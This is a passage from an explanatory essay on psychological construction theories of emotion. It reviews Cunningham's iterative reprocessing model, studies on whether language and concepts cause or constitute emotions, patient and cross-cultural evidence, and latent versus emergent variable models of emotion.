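4. The orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, adds what she has learned about the context, including that nobody needs to run from a cinema screen.
5. If her evaluation is still uncertain or conflicted, the anterior cingulate cortex may signal that more passes are needed. Areas at the sides of the prefrontal cortex then help her attend to some aspects of the scene and ignore others. She might concentrate on the special effects to calm down, or on the heroine's danger if she wants to be scared.

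The amygdala takes part in every pass, so reflection changes the gut reaction rather than simply replacing it. This blurs the usual distinction between having an emotion and regulating it, because both involve the same system. The model plausibly explains how Alice can be scared of something she knows is harmless. The first passes make little use of that knowledge, and by the time later passes use it, her heart is already pounding.

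### How strong is the evidence for repeated passes?

Cunningham and Zelazo acknowledged that nobody had yet studied how fast the passes occur. They suggested that each takes about 200 milliseconds, based on research into how often the brain updates working memory. They thought the first few would usually happen before the person was aware of what had triggered them. In one study they cite, electrodes in the human amygdala recorded changes in activity about 200, 400 and 600 milliseconds after people saw a picture. Repeated passes could produce this rhythm, but the recordings don't show that each change was a new evaluation.

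There is better evidence that people start evaluating things automatically and evaluate them further when they intend to. In an experiment by Cunningham and others, people judged either whether items were good or bad, or whether they were abstract or concrete. Electrical activity in the brain began to differ between good and bad items after about 450 milliseconds, whichever judgment people were making. From about 800 milliseconds, the difference was larger when people were judging whether the items were good or bad.

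A brain-imaging study gave similar results. Activity in the amygdala correlated with how emotional each item seemed to people in both tasks. Activity in several prefrontal areas correlated with how much people said they tried to control their first response, and this correlation was stronger when they were judging whether items were good or bad.

In another experiment, white participants saw Black and white faces for either 30 milliseconds, too briefly to notice them, or 525 milliseconds. With the brief exposure, their amygdalas responded more to Black faces. With the longer one, this difference was no longer reliable, but some prefrontal areas responded more to Black faces. A larger increase in activity in one of these areas predicted a larger decrease in the amygdala's response. Cunningham and Zelazo call this preliminary evidence that people re-evaluated the faces when they had time.

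Reflection doesn't always weaken the first reaction, though. When other researchers showed participants pictures of members of stigmatized groups, such as obese people, both the amygdala and the prefrontal areas were more active. Cunningham and Zelazo suggest that the participants felt less need to suppress these reactions and so may have strengthened them. This explanation is possible, but it makes the model harder to test, since extra prefrontal activity can accompany either a weaker or a stronger reaction.

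These studies support the claim that quick and reflective processes interact, but they don't rule out two separate systems, because a slow system could also correct a fast one. Brain imaging alone can't show which account is right, because it tracks changes in blood flow over several seconds and would miss passes lasting a fifth of a second.

### From good and bad to relief and disappointment

In 2007, Cunningham and Zelazo said little about particular emotions, but they left a question for future research about how anger, fear, hate and love contribute to a general sense of good or bad. Cunningham later asked the reverse, how evaluations of good and bad contribute to emotions. He and Jay Van Bavel applied the model to emotion in 2009. In *Emotional States from Affective Dynamics*, Cunningham, Dunfield and Stillman (2013) then proposed that emotions arise, at least in part, from the way representations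 of valence change over time. Valence is how good or bad something is for the person, and an affective trajectory is the path valence takes over time.

The following illustrative numbers are invented and don't come from Cunningham. They range from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good).

| What happens to Alice | Valence before | Valence now | Change | Suitable word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She hears a growl behind her, then sees that it is a dog on a lead | −0.8 | −0.1 | +0.7 | Relief |
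| She is looking forward to dinner with her husband, then he calls to say he will be late | +0.6 | −0.1 | −0.7 | Disappointment |

Alice ends at −0.1 both times, so a researcher who asked only how good or bad she felt at the end could not tell relief from disappointment. Her expectations also matter. If she were at −0.1 and expected to fall to −0.8, "dread" would describe her feeling better than either word in the table.

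Kirkland and Cunningham (2011), in *Mapping emotions through time*, examined whether people use emotion words in line with such paths. In two studies, they gave participants simple cues about how good or bad things had been, what someone predicted and how things turned out. From these cues alone, participants reliably distinguished between emotion words. They tended to say a situation would cause anger if someone had predicted something good and the outcome was worse than expected, and sadness if the prediction was already bad and the outcome was worse still.

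This helps explain how anger and fear can differ even at the same level of displeasure and arousal, a problem that Russell's two dimensions left open. Anger could involve expecting something good that has just failed to happen, while fear could involve expecting something bad to happen soon.

But the path of valence probably isn't enough to separate all emotions. Alice's disappointment about dinner follows the same kind of path that participants linked to anger. Her valence could fall from +0.6 to −0.1 in either case, and whether she is disappointed or angry may depend on whether she thinks her husband is to blame.

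Like Lindquist's experiments on faces, these studies don't show what people feel, because participants only chose words for situations. The emotions were also more distinct when participants had to think in categories than when they could report several emotions to different degrees, so some of the separation between anger and sadness may have come from how the researchers asked the question.

The idea that emotions are paths has since appeared in mathematical psychology. In *Emotion trajectories on a latent affective manifold*, Salibayeva and Townsend criticize standard computational models for representing an emotion as a single point, and offer a formal framework that represents it as a trajectory. Their framework resembles Cunningham's proposal but does not test it.

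### Microstates, macrostates and attractors

A microstate is one exact pattern of activity in the brain, and a macrostate is the overall mental state that it produces, such as being afraid. Cunningham and colleagues propose that many microstates can produce the same macrostate, much as many arrangements of cars can make a traffic jam. Alice's brain might therefore be in quite different microstates when she fears the bear and when she fears missing her flight. This would help explain why researchers have not found one pattern of brain activity for all cases of fear.

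Many patterns are possible, yet people keep having the same few emotions. The proposed explanation is that some emotions are attractors, states that a system tends to fall into from nearby states and then stay in for a while. Wood and Coan (2023), in *Beyond nature versus nurture*, compare the development of attractors to water running downhill, which carves a gully that later water is more likely to follow. They suggest that newborns have only two such states, fussy and content, and that more develop as children learn which responses help them reach their goals.

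An attractor is harder to leave than to enter, just as it takes more effort to climb out of a gully than to slide into one. This could explain why Alice remains shaken after the bear has gone. Wood and Coan predict that the emotions people enter fastest will tend to fade slowest, which is useful because evidence could show it to be wrong. Without such predictions, calling an emotion an attractor does little more than restate that people often get angry or afraid and stay that way for a time.

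Wood and Coan also cite research in which mathematical models of changing systems usefully described how people's feelings rise and fall. This makes the general approach more credible, but a model can describe these changes accurately even if their pattern over time is not what makes a state fear or anger.

### Barrett's doubt about the hierarchy

Barrett considers Cunningham an ally, but she has questioned his model's assumption that the brain is organized as a hierarchy, with information passing from automatic to reflective stages. She associates this assumption with the view that the brain mainly responds to stimuli. In her later theory, the brain is always predicting, so processing has no clear first stage.

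This is a serious objection to the fixed order of the 2007 model, although the first pass in that model already draws on the person's existing attitudes. It is a weaker objection to the idea of affective trajectories, since they include expectations. Barrett herself thinks the model would be a powerful way to study how emotions change over time if its order were less strict.

### Does an emotion need a body?

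In 2013, the journal *Emotion Review* published a special section on psychological construction. It included the article by Cunningham and colleagues, one by Lindquist, and one on the OCC model, which classifies emotions by the kinds of situation they represent. The editors asked all contributors whether emotion needs a body or the brain can construct it alone.

The 2007 version of Cunningham's model suggests that the body contributes to evaluation but is not needed to start it. Alice's heart speeds up only after she has evaluated the monster as bad, so her first evaluation can't depend on her racing heart. Information about her heart then feeds into later passes of evaluation. Even then, her brain uses a representation of her body, which could in principle be inaccurate.

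MacCormack and Lindquist (2016) include Cunningham and colleagues among the psychological constructionists whose views are consistent with the idea that representations of the body help constitute emotion. The 2007 model is compatible with this idea, but that doesn't mean every emotion must include such a representation. If the way valence changes over time were enough for some emotions, a creature could have them without sensing its body.

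Whether a path of evaluations counts as an emotion depends on what valence is. A series of judgments made without feeling, like the depressed patient's view of the sunset, could also go from good to bad. Cunningham and Zelazo seem to mean evaluations that involve feeling, because they describe the information in each pass as affective and include arousal as well as valence. But they left open how these processes produce the conscious sense that something is good or bad. Until someone answers that question, we can't tell from the model whether a path of unfelt evaluations would be an emotion or only a record of how things had gone.

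### Where words and concepts come in

Cunningham gives words a smaller role than Lindquist does. In his account, a word such as "fear" can label a trajectory, but the shared name can also mislead scientists into thinking that all fears share an essence. The model's ingredients include evaluations, goals and information about the context, but not language.

It is less clear whether the model requires emotion concepts. Wood and Coan read the 2013 article as saying that an emotion can't emerge without an emotion concept, and they disagree. They accept that a concept can change the course of an emotion but think fear becomes a stable state because its effects on the brain, body and behaviour reinforce one another. If their reading is right, Cunningham is closer to Barrett than his focus on valence suggests.

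Words could also influence emotions during the reflective passes. Cunningham and Zelazo say that rules determine which aspects of a situation receive attention in these passes, and adults probably put some of these rules into words. Alice might tell herself, "It's only a film." She might also call her pounding heart "excitement", which could lead her to evaluate the next scene more favourably, changing her trajectory and so perhaps her emotion.

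Language would then influence some emotions, mostly after the first few passes, but it wouldn't be a necessary part of them. Cunningham and Zelazo don't say that the rules have to be verbal. Researchers could test whether the reflective passes depend on inner speech by asking people to reconsider an upsetting picture while repeating a nonsense syllable, which makes it hard to talk to oneself silently. If their evaluations changed as much as usual, the reflective passes probably don't depend on it.

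## Does language cause emotions or form part of them?

Cunningham leaves language off his list of ingredients, Lindquist puts it on hers, and Russell thinks Alice can run from the bear in distress without any help from words. It is hard to know how much they disagree, because the claim that language plays a role in emotion could mean any of these things:

1. Words help children build emotion concepts.
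2. Words influence an emotion as it happens. If another hiker tells Alice that she looks terrified, this might frighten her more or help her to collect herself.
3. Language is a background condition for emotion. Alice couldn't be afraid if she had never learned a language, but no word has to be active in her brain while she is afraid.
4. A word, or a concept that depends on words, is part of the emotion.

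Lindquist, Satpute and Gendron (2015), in *Does language do more than communicate emotion?*, write that basic emotion theorists give language a minor role, such as identifying or expressing an emotion that has already formed. These theorists could still accept that words help children learn about emotions and that the right word can calm someone down, but they would find it much harder to accept that emotions need language or that language forms part of them.

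A background condition for an emotion is less specific to that emotion than a part of it is. Cutting off the oxygen to Alice's brain would end her fear, but it would also end her ability to do sums or remember her address.

### Words without concepts, and concepts without words

A word is a form that speakers share, such as the sound "fear", while a concept is a kind of knowledge, and people can have either without the other. In semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys knowledge of what things are, patients can repeat "violin" or "caterpillar" with no idea what it means, according to *An update on semantic dementia*. Someone with a name on the tip of her tongue knows what she wants to name but can't recall the word. Many English speakers knew the pleasure of seeing a rival fail before they heard the word "schadenfreude".

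A theory of emotion can therefore require concepts without requiring words. Barrett's later theory does this, since it allows that animals without words also categorize. Most of the account she and Miller published in 2026 could apply to a creature that had never heard a word.

Lindquist, Gendron and Satpute, in *Language and emotion*, come closer to treating the word itself as part of the emotion. They call the word "anger" "in part constitutive of an angry feeling" because, they argue, it supports the knowledge a person uses to make sense of her state. They add that she doesn't have to say the word or even think it. But a word can support that knowledge without being part of the feeling. To show that it is, they would need evidence that the brain's representation of the word becomes active, perhaps without her noticing, whenever she is angry.

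### How to tell a part from a cause

In his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*, the philosopher Carl Craver proposed a way to recognize the working parts of a process. Scientists have good grounds for counting something as a part when three conditions hold:

1. It lies inside the system that carries out the process.
2. Changing what it does changes the process.
3. Changing the process changes what it does.

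Craver called this two-way relationship mutual manipulability. In a car, for example, jamming a piston makes the engine falter, and speeding up the engine makes the pistons move faster, so the pistons are parts of the running engine. Turning the ignition key also changes what the engine does, but speeding up the engine doesn't turn the key, so the key is only a cause.

In Alice's case, the test is that weakening her concept of fear should alter her fear, and frightening her should activate the concept. Nearly all experiments on language and emotion cover only the first half of this test. The experimenter changes people's access to a word or concept and finds that something about their emotions changes. The word or concept could be a cause of the emotion or a part of it, since changing it would change the emotion either way. If hearing the word "fear" made Alice's heart speed up, the word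 might have triggered her fear from outside, as a loud bang could, or it might have activated one of the fear's components. The size of the effect wouldn't show which had happened, since a bang might affect her heart more than any single component does.

Language could pass both halves of the test without being part of an emotion. Words might affect fear, and fear might bring words to mind, just as two people in an argument can each make the other angrier without either person's anger being part of the other's. Craver therefore also requires the part to lie inside the system, and a theorist needs some independent reason to think that language does.

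Another difficulty is that nobody can change Alice's fear without changing some of its components. To frighten her, an experimenter has to show her a bear, say, and the sight of the bear might activate her concept directly. In 2021, Craver, Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich responded to this kind of objection by proposing, roughly, that the parts of a process are whatever lies on the causal path between its starting conditions and its outcome. On this version, something can be both a cause and a part. The bear's appearance leads Alice's brain to categorize the situation, which speeds up her heart and sends her running. The categorization counts as part of her fear because it lies between the bear's appearance and these responses.

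That works only if her fear is the whole sequence from the bear's appearance to her flight, which some theorists deny. If van Heijst and colleagues were right to separate emotions from feelings in their 2025 exchange with Barrett, a concept could be part of Alice's feeling but at most a cause or effect of her emotion. If Barrett was right to reject the separation, the concept is part of the emotion. The two sides could agree about every causal link in the sequence and still disagree about which parts of it make up the emotion, so experiments on words can't settle this by themselves.

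For Russell, the concept of fear is the standard for whether an episode counts as fear, and is neither a cause nor a component of a typical episode. Suppose a government defines a mountain as anything over 600 metres high and then lowers the limit to 500. Some hills become mountains without changing physically. In the same way, a change in the English concept of fear could change whether Alice's encounter counts as fear without changing her heartbeat.

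### An experiment on felt fear

The best-known attempt to construct fear in a laboratory comes from 2008. Lindquist and Barrett, in *Constructing Emotion*, combined an unpleasant feeling with knowledge about fear to see whether the two together would make people afraid. The 108 participants, all students at Boston College, went through three stages:

1. Each student told a story about a photograph of two men talking. One group described the man who looked slightly frightened, and another described the man who looked slightly angry. A third group saw a cropped version of the picture and made up a conversation about the trees of New England.
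2. Each student listened to music and imagined a scene, which put half of them in an unpleasant, highly aroused state and the rest in a neutral one. They tracked their feelings on a computerized grid of pleasantness and arousal, and moved on once they had stayed in the right area for four or five minutes.
3. Each student read a list of 50 risky activities, such as regularly cycling without a helmet, and marked the ones they would be likely to do.

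The researchers treated unwillingness to take risks as a sign of fear. They avoided asking the students whether they felt afraid, because students who had just told a story about fear might have chosen the word for that reason alone. The table shows the average number of activities the students accepted.

| Story | Unpleasant, aroused state | Neutral state |
|---|---|---|
| Frightened man | 20.50 | 23.61 |
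| Angry man | 26.16 | 21.72 |
| Trees | 25.72 | 22.56 |

Among students in the unpleasant state, those who had told the fear story accepted about five fewer activities than those who had talked about trees. Among students in the neutral state, those who had told the fear story accepted about one more. So the fear story reduced risk-taking only when the students also felt bad, as Lindquist and Barrett had predicted. The overall test for an interaction between story and feeling just missed statistical significance (p < .058), but a planned test of the predicted pattern was significant (p < .01).

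The averages also allow an interpretation less favorable to the theory. The supposedly frightened students accepted only about one activity fewer than calm students who had told the anger story. They differed more from the other students who felt bad, who accepted more risks than the calm students did. Perhaps unpleasant arousal made people a little reckless and the fear story cancelled this effect. Or students who felt bad and had just been thinking about a frightened man may have judged binge drinking unwise without feeling any fear. With about 18 students in each group and no direct measure of fear, the experiment can't rule this out.

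Lindquist and Barrett ruled out one simple causal explanation, that the fear story led students to relive frightening memories while the music played and that these memories frightened them. The story a student told made no detectable difference to the scenes she later said she had imagined.

They interpret the result as showing that thoughts such as "the world is threatening" don't cause fear, because "they constitute it". The experiment can't support this over the causal reading, since it changed only the supposed ingredients of fear and looked for a change in fear, which both readings predict. It didn't test whether people who are already afraid come to use the concept more.

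The experiment also did not isolate the effect of words. The students who described the frightened man used an average of 5.4 words or phrases related to fear, compared with about 0.2 in the other groups, so the task brought to mind the word, the concept and probably an image of a frightened person. Later accounts put more emphasis on the word. Lindquist, Gendron and Satpute describe these students as having been primed with the word "fear", and Lindquist, MacCormack and Shablack, in *The role of language in emotion*, write that they were exposed to labels for fear. A group who watched a silent film of a frightened person, without talking or writing, would have helped to show whether the word mattered.

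Other evidence suggests that naming a feeling can change it. Lindquist, Satpute and Gendron describe an experiment in which people did stressful mental arithmetic. Those who labelled their emotions had greater resistance in their blood vessels, which goes with feeling threatened, while those who didn't had a pattern more typical of active coping. In another experiment, people with a spider phobia walked closer to a caged spider after describing their situation in emotion words than after using neutral words. So naming an emotion may sometimes strengthen it and sometimes weaken it. Lindquist suggests that naming can turn vague displeasure into definite fear, or identify the fear so that the person can do something about it.

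Naming a fear that is already under way can calm it, but this doesn't prove that the word acts on the fear from outside, though that is the obvious reading. The word could also be part of the fear, since a part can restrain the whole, as the brakes do in a car.

### Does fear bring words into play?

The other half of Craver's test is to start with the emotion and look for a response in the supposed part. Brain scans come closest to this. In her 2017 review, also called *The role of language in emotion*, Lindquist compares a meta-analysis of emotion studies with one of studies in which people judged the meanings of words. Several brain areas were active in both kinds of study, including parts of the prefrontal cortex and the sides of the temporal lobes.

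This overlap is expected if emotions include concepts, but it isn't specific enough to show that they include words, because the shared areas help people retrieve many kinds of knowledge. Participants in emotion studies also often have to rate or name their feelings, which would engage these areas even if the feelings themselves didn't.

Lindquist recommends briefly disrupting language areas with magnetic pulses to see how this affects people's emotions. This would be a good test if researchers combined it with recordings from people who face a threat and have no reason to put it into words. The case for treating the word "fear" as part of the emotion would be strong if a pattern of brain activity specific to that word appeared before people's hearts sped up, and if disrupting the pattern changed their fear but not their alertness or ability to move. If the pattern appeared only after the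 heart and legs had responded, the word would look more like an effect.

### Patients who lose their concepts

Semantic dementia offers a more drastic test than any laboratory manipulation because the loss of semantic memory is large and permanent. In *Emotion Perception, but not Affect Perception, Is Impaired With Semantic Memory Loss* (2014), Lindquist, Gendron and colleagues asked three patients and 44 healthy people of similar age to sort photographs of faces into whatever groups they found meaningful. The faces were posed to look angry, disgusted, afraid, sad, happy or neutral.

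Almost all the healthy people (96%) sorted the faces into six or more piles. One patient made three piles, which he called "happy", "nothing" and "rough", and the other two made four each. The patients rarely mixed pleasant faces with unpleasant ones, but they often mixed faces showing different negative emotions. These mix-ups involved 47%, 44% and 36% of the faces for the three patients, compared with an average of 22% for the healthy group. The patient with the 36% rate did not differ reliably from the healthy group by the usual standard.

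Poor eyesight or confusion about the task can't easily explain the results, because the patients could sort the same photographs by person. When the researchers started each pile with a picture of one woman making the relevant expression, one patient sorted every face correctly and the other two improved, so the patients could see that one scowl looked like another. Labelling the piles "anger", "disgust" and so on didn't help, presumably because the labels meant little to them.

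The researchers conclude that people need emotion concepts to see a face as angry rather than just unpleasant. This is plausible, and it favors the constitutive reading for perception, because seeing a face *as angry* seems to consist partly in applying a concept of anger to it. The same argument doesn't apply to being angry. Alice could have a racing heart, a sense of danger and an urge to run without applying any concept of fear to herself, and whether that would be fear is the question in dispute.

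The study also can't separate the loss of words from the loss of concepts, because semantic dementia impairs both. *An update on semantic dementia* reports that patients also do badly on tests that need no words, such as matching objects by meaning, knowing what colour something should be, or showing how to use a tool.

Strokes can cause semantic aphasia, in which people keep the knowledge but struggle to retrieve what a task calls for. They do much better when given a helpful cue. In *Impaired emotion perception and categorization in semantic aphasia*, Souter, Lindquist and Jefferies (2021) gave the sorting task to seven such patients and 33 healthy people. In the free sort, the patients placed only 35% of the faces correctly on average, no better than the three patients with semantic dementia. Like those three, they mostly confused negative emotions with one another.

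But the patients with aphasia benefited from word labels. Their accuracy rose by 20.4 percentage points when the piles had emotion words on them, compared with 9.9 points for the healthy group. The faces also appeared one at a time in the labelled version, which may have made sorting easier for everyone. That probably doesn't explain the patients' extra gain. The faces appeared one at a time when the piles had example pictures too, and the patients didn't gain reliably more than the healthy group in that version.

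Together, the two studies help to separate the role of words from that of concepts. A word helps when a person still has the concept but has trouble accessing it, and does little when the person has lost the concept. This suggests that people recognize the face mainly by using their conceptual knowledge, and that the word is a cue to that knowledge. Tone of voice can also be a cue. In a second experiment, six of the patients with aphasia were more accurate when they heard a tone of voice that matched the face than when they heard one expressing a different emotion that was equally pleasant or unpleasant, such as an angry voice before a sad face.

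Patients can also lose this ability for reasons other than losing concepts. *Discrete Neural Correlates for the Recognition of Negative Emotions* compares three conditions in the same family of dementias. On a standard test, healthy people recognized 83% of angry faces, patients with semantic dementia 60%, patients whose main difficulty was producing speech 56%, and those whose illness mainly affected their behaviour 58%. Miller, Hsieh and colleagues (2011), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, likewise found that patients with semantic dementia, the behavioural form and Alzheimer's disease did about equally badly on tests of emotion in faces, and they attribute this to different underlying problems in each group.

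Which side of the brain is damaged also matters. Semantic dementia usually damages the left side more, but *A tale of two hemispheres* describes ten patients with more damage on the right. They had more trouble recognizing anger than twelve patients with mainly left-sided damage, even after the researchers adjusted for how well each patient could process faces and meanings. Something other than a loss of knowledge must have contributed to their difficulty.

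None of these studies measured whether the patients could feel afraid or angry. Lindquist, Gendron and colleagues chose patients who still behaved normally and approached and avoided things as other people do, so that a general loss of feeling couldn't explain the results. This was sensible for a study of faces, but it means the patients' own fear may have been largely intact. Testing this would be hard because patients who no longer understand "afraid" can't use the word to report how they feel. Researchers would have to rely on bodily responses and behaviour, which Barrett doesn't accept as a sure sign of any particular emotion.

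### Speakers with one word for anger and disgust

If people need separate words to perceive anger and disgust as different, speakers of a language that lacks those words should have trouble telling the two apart. In *Categorical Perception of Emotional Facial Expressions Does Not Require Lexical Categories* (2011), Disa Sauter, Olivier Le Guen and Daniel Haun tested this by comparing German speakers with speakers of Yucatec Maya, a language of Mexico that doesn't have separate words for anger and disgust.

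The researchers asked people to name the emotions in photographs. The German speakers used different words for angry and disgusted faces, but the Yucatec Maya speakers did not. Then both groups saw a face from a series in which one expression gradually blended into another, and after a short delay they had to pick it out from a pair. People usually do better at this when the two faces fall on opposite sides of a boundary between categories, even if the physical difference between them is no greater. For anger and disgust, this advantage was equally large in both groups, and as large as for pairs of emotions that both languages name separately.

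This is strong evidence that people can perceive the boundary without separate words for its two sides. It seems to conflict with the experiment on chimpanzee expressions, in which only adults who had learned nonsense names perceived a boundary. One difference is that Yucatec Maya speakers had seen angry and disgusted people all their lives, while the chimpanzee faces were new. Names may help people learn unfamiliar categories faster but be unnecessary for familiar ones.

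A construction theorist can reply that speakers of Yucatec Maya may well have separate concepts of anger and disgust, which they express in phrases or learn from what angry and disgusted people do. That reply works for Barrett's later theory, in which concepts matter and words are an aid, but not for the claim that each emotion concept depends on its own word.

Lindquist and her colleagues point to a different cross-cultural study, in which Gendron and others (2014) gave the face-sorting task to members of the Himba, a Herero-speaking people of Namibia. The Himba participants sorted the faces in much the same way as one another, but their piles didn't match the six English categories. Giving them translations of the English words didn't make the piles match either, although Herero has a word, "okupindika", that the researchers used for anger.

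The two studies can both be right, because they asked people to do different things. Someone can see that two faces differ without thinking they belong in separate piles, as the patients with dementia also showed. The Himba results suggest that cultures differ in how people group faces, but they are weak evidence that vocabulary is responsible, since providing the words made so little difference. The Himba may have different concepts, or may just find photographs of posed expressions odd.

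### What each theory needs

The table sets out what each theory claims about language, with words and concepts in separate columns.

| Theory | Words help build concepts | Words influence an emotion as it happens | Emotions require language | Words are part of emotions | Concepts are part of emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell | Probably | Yes, when people recognize or regulate their emotions | No | No | Only of the experience of recognizing an emotion |
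| Barrett, conceptual act theory | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Language is an ingredient, but nobody has to name the emotion | Yes |
| Barrett, theory of constructed emotion | Yes | Yes | No | In some instances | Yes |
| Lindquist | Yes | Yes | Yes in 2017, though not consistently | Yes, in most of her statements | Yes |
| Cunningham | Not addressed | Possibly, after the first few passes | No | No | Disputed |

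Russell's theory doesn't depend on any of the strong claims about language. He could explain the 2008 experiment by saying that the fear story changed how students interpreted their unpleasant feelings, and so how risky the world seemed to them. Evidence that distress, planning and flight don't occur in people who lack the concept of fear would challenge his theory, but the patient studies didn't look for this. Cunningham's theory also depends only on the modest claim that words can redirect an emotion once a person begins to reflect.

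Both of Barrett's theories require concepts to be part of emotions. The patient studies support this fairly well for perceiving emotion in other people. For feeling an emotion oneself, the direct evidence is mostly the 2008 experiment and similar studies, which fit a causal reading just as well. The later theory is easier to defend than the earlier one because it is compatible with the Yucatec Maya results and doesn't require every emotion to involve a word.

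There is good evidence that words can influence emotions and how people perceive them, and reasonable evidence that words help people learn emotion concepts. Lindquist's stronger claim, that language is necessary for emotion, has the least support. No experiment has yet shown that fear or anger disappears when people lose the word for it but keep the concept. Until one does, the evidence supports the version of her theory that she now defends with Frye, in which words help people acquire and use the concepts that shape their emotions.

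## Are emotions hidden causes or composites of their parts?

Nobody can measure Alice's fear directly. Researchers can ask how distressed she is, record her heart rate, film her face and see whether she runs, but they need a rule that connects these measurements to fear. In a latent-variable model, fear is a hidden state that causes what they measure, while in an emergent-variable model, fear is made up of what they measure. Barrett (2011) argues in *Bridging Token Identity Theory and Supervenience Theory Through Psychological Construction* that scientists who don't state which model they use are still doing philosophy "in stealth".

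### One hidden cause

The latent-variable model has one equation for each sign:

x_j = λ_j η + ε_j

- x_j is the measured strength of sign number j. Here sign 1 is the distress Alice reports, sign 2 is her heart rate, and sign 3 is how strongly she avoids the bear.
- η (eta) is the strength of the hidden emotion.
- λ_j (lambda) is the loading of sign j, meaning how strongly the emotion affects it.
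- ε_j (epsilon) is everything else that affects sign j, such as Alice's fitness or a loose electrode.

*A critical review of scoring options for clinical measurement tools* traces this model to classical test theory, which treats a test score as a true score plus random error.

To see what the model predicts, put the emotion and all the signs on scales with a standard deviation of 1, and assume that the ε terms are unrelated to the emotion and to one another. Any two signs then have only the emotion in common, and their correlation is the product of their loadings. Suppose the loadings are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6:

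| Pair of signs | Product of loadings | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Distress and heart rate | 0.8 × 0.7 | 0.56 |
| Distress and avoidance | 0.8 × 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Heart rate and avoidance | 0.7 × 0.6 | 0.42 |

With only three signs, the model is hard to refute because a researcher can adjust three loadings to match three correlations. A fourth sign makes it testable. If Alice's eyes also widen, with a loading of 0.5, the researcher has to match six correlations with only four loadings. The four signs can be split into two pairs in three ways, and if the model is right, multiplying the two pairs' correlations gives the same answer each time. Here 0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.40 × 0.42 all equal 0.168. If real measurements depart from this rule by more than chance, one hidden cause isn't enough to explain them.

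Weak correlations among the signs of an emotion don't by themselves refute the hidden-cause model. The 10 to 15% of shared variance that Russell cited against basic emotion theory corresponds to a correlation of 0.32 to 0.39. If all the signs loaded equally on fear, each loading would be about 0.6, and fear would account for roughly a third of the variation in each sign, enough to make it a cause worth knowing about.

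### A sum of components

The emergent-variable model has a single equation, with the emotion on the left:

η = Σ γ_j x_j + ζ

The measurements x_j are the same as before but are now components of the emotion rather than signs of it. The weight γ_j (gamma) is how much component j contributes. Σ (sigma) means multiplying each component by its weight and adding the results. ζ (zeta) is any part of the emotion missing from the researcher's list.

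Socioeconomic status is a standard example of a composite. It combines income, education and occupation rather than acting as a hidden cause of all three, so a pay rise increases a person's status even if her education stays the same.

Suppose the weights for fear are 0.5 for distress, 0.3 for heart rate and 0.2 for avoidance, and that ζ is zero. When Alice meets the bear, all three are two standard deviations above her average, so her fear is 2.0. When she worries about share prices, her distress and avoidance are one standard deviation above her average and her heart rate is normal, so her fear is 0.7. The model doesn't constrain how the components correlate across many such occasions. The sum would have a value whether the correlations were 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42 or all zero.

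### How closely do feeling, face and body move together?

The latent-variable model makes riskier predictions about coherence, the degree to which feelings, behaviour and bodily responses rise and fall together. Mauss, Zerwas and colleagues (2024), in *Coherence of emotional response systems*, derive three predictions from the model's simplest version. Coherence should increase as the emotion gets stronger, be about equal for every pair of systems, and not depend on the emotion, the person or the situation. The second prediction does not follow from the equation alone, because unequal loadings produce unequal correlations, as in the table above.

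The best summary figures for faces come from a meta-analysis described in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*. It covered 76 studies designed to test basic emotion theory, with 4,487 participants in total. The correlation between the expected facial expression and a measure of the emotion averaged 0.31. People made the expected face in only about 22% of their emotional experiences.

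These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that fear or anger reliably produces its own facial expression. Basic emotion theorists attribute such variation to other influences, such as differences in facial muscles and measurement error, all of which belong in ε.

Looking only for six textbook faces may also understate the connection. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* reports an analysis of 45,231 facial reactions to 2,185 videos, mostly from North America, Europe and Japan. The researchers found 21 dimensions in what people said they felt, and facial movements predicted at least 12 of them. This is some evidence that feelings and facial movements go together, but not necessarily that a hidden emotion causes both. A funny video might make people smile by one route and report amusement by another, which would be enough to make smiles and reports correlate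 across videos. The evidence for a hidden emotion would be stronger if, among people watching the same video, those who smiled more also felt more amused.

Bodily responses seem to track feelings less closely. Laulan, Millet and Rimmele (2026), in *Emotional Coherence Under Hypoxia and Aging*, describe the correlations of reported feelings with heart rate and skin conductance in young adults as small to moderate. Cuve, Harper and colleagues (2023), in *Coherence and divergence in autonomic‐subjective affective space*, see little evidence of coherence in earlier experiments, but note that most analysed one signal at a time or analysed feelings and bodily responses separately. Weak signals in the heart and sweat glands might add up to a stronger one.

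The results also depend on whether a researcher compares different people or the same person at different moments. An athlete with a slow resting pulse can look calm compared with other people even when she is terrified. Comparing her with herself at other moments removes this problem, and it is closer to what both models describe, which is how an emotion occurs within a person.

Coherence also varies in ways that the simplest latent-variable model doesn't predict. Laulan and colleagues cite evidence that suppressing an emotion weakens the connection between feelings and the body, while accepting it doesn't. In another study they cite, older adults had more coherence than younger ones during sadness. Mauss and colleagues conclude from two decades of research that some coherence exists, but how much depends on the emotion, the person, the context and which systems researchers compare. A defender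 of hidden causes can let the loadings vary too, but then has to explain why they vary.

Laulan and colleagues plan to interfere with coherence directly. They will show pictures to 40 older adults and 80 younger ones, and half of the younger adults will breathe air with about 12% oxygen, roughly what a climber gets at 4,000 metres. For each person, they will correlate ratings of arousal with heart rate and skin conductance across the pictures. They expect low oxygen to weaken the correlations by making the body's signals less informative to the brain. That result would support the constructionist idea that people use those signals to work out how they feel. It would not rule out a hidden cause, because low oxygen could also disturb the heart directly and so add to ε. With 40 people in each group, the study can also miss differences smaller than medium-to-large.

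### Coan's case for emergent variables

The psychologist James Coan compared the two models in 2010, using the example of a charging bear. In the latent model, as Mauss and colleagues quote him, the bear activates fear, and fear activates the feelings, bodily changes and behaviour. In Coan's alternative, emotions "do not cause, but rather are caused by, the measured indicators of emotion". Alice's distress, racing heart and flight each have their own causes, and together they make up her fear. Coan and Marlen Gonzalez wrote the chapter "Emotions as Emergent Variables" for the 2015 collection *The Psychological Construction of Emotion*.

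"Caused" is slightly misleading here, because a higher income is part of a higher socioeconomic status and doesn't bring it about later. If the equation describes what fear consists of, Alice's distress is likewise part of her fear.

Coan's model is attractive because it needs no master circuit for each emotion and doesn't require an emotion's components to correlate. The absence of a master circuit fits fairly well with what neuroscientists know about defensive behaviour. Barrett notes that freezing, heightened startle and avoidance each have a different, well-described circuit, and that none of these is the circuit for fear in general. A basic emotion theorist could reply that something further upstream coordinates all three, but would need to identify it.

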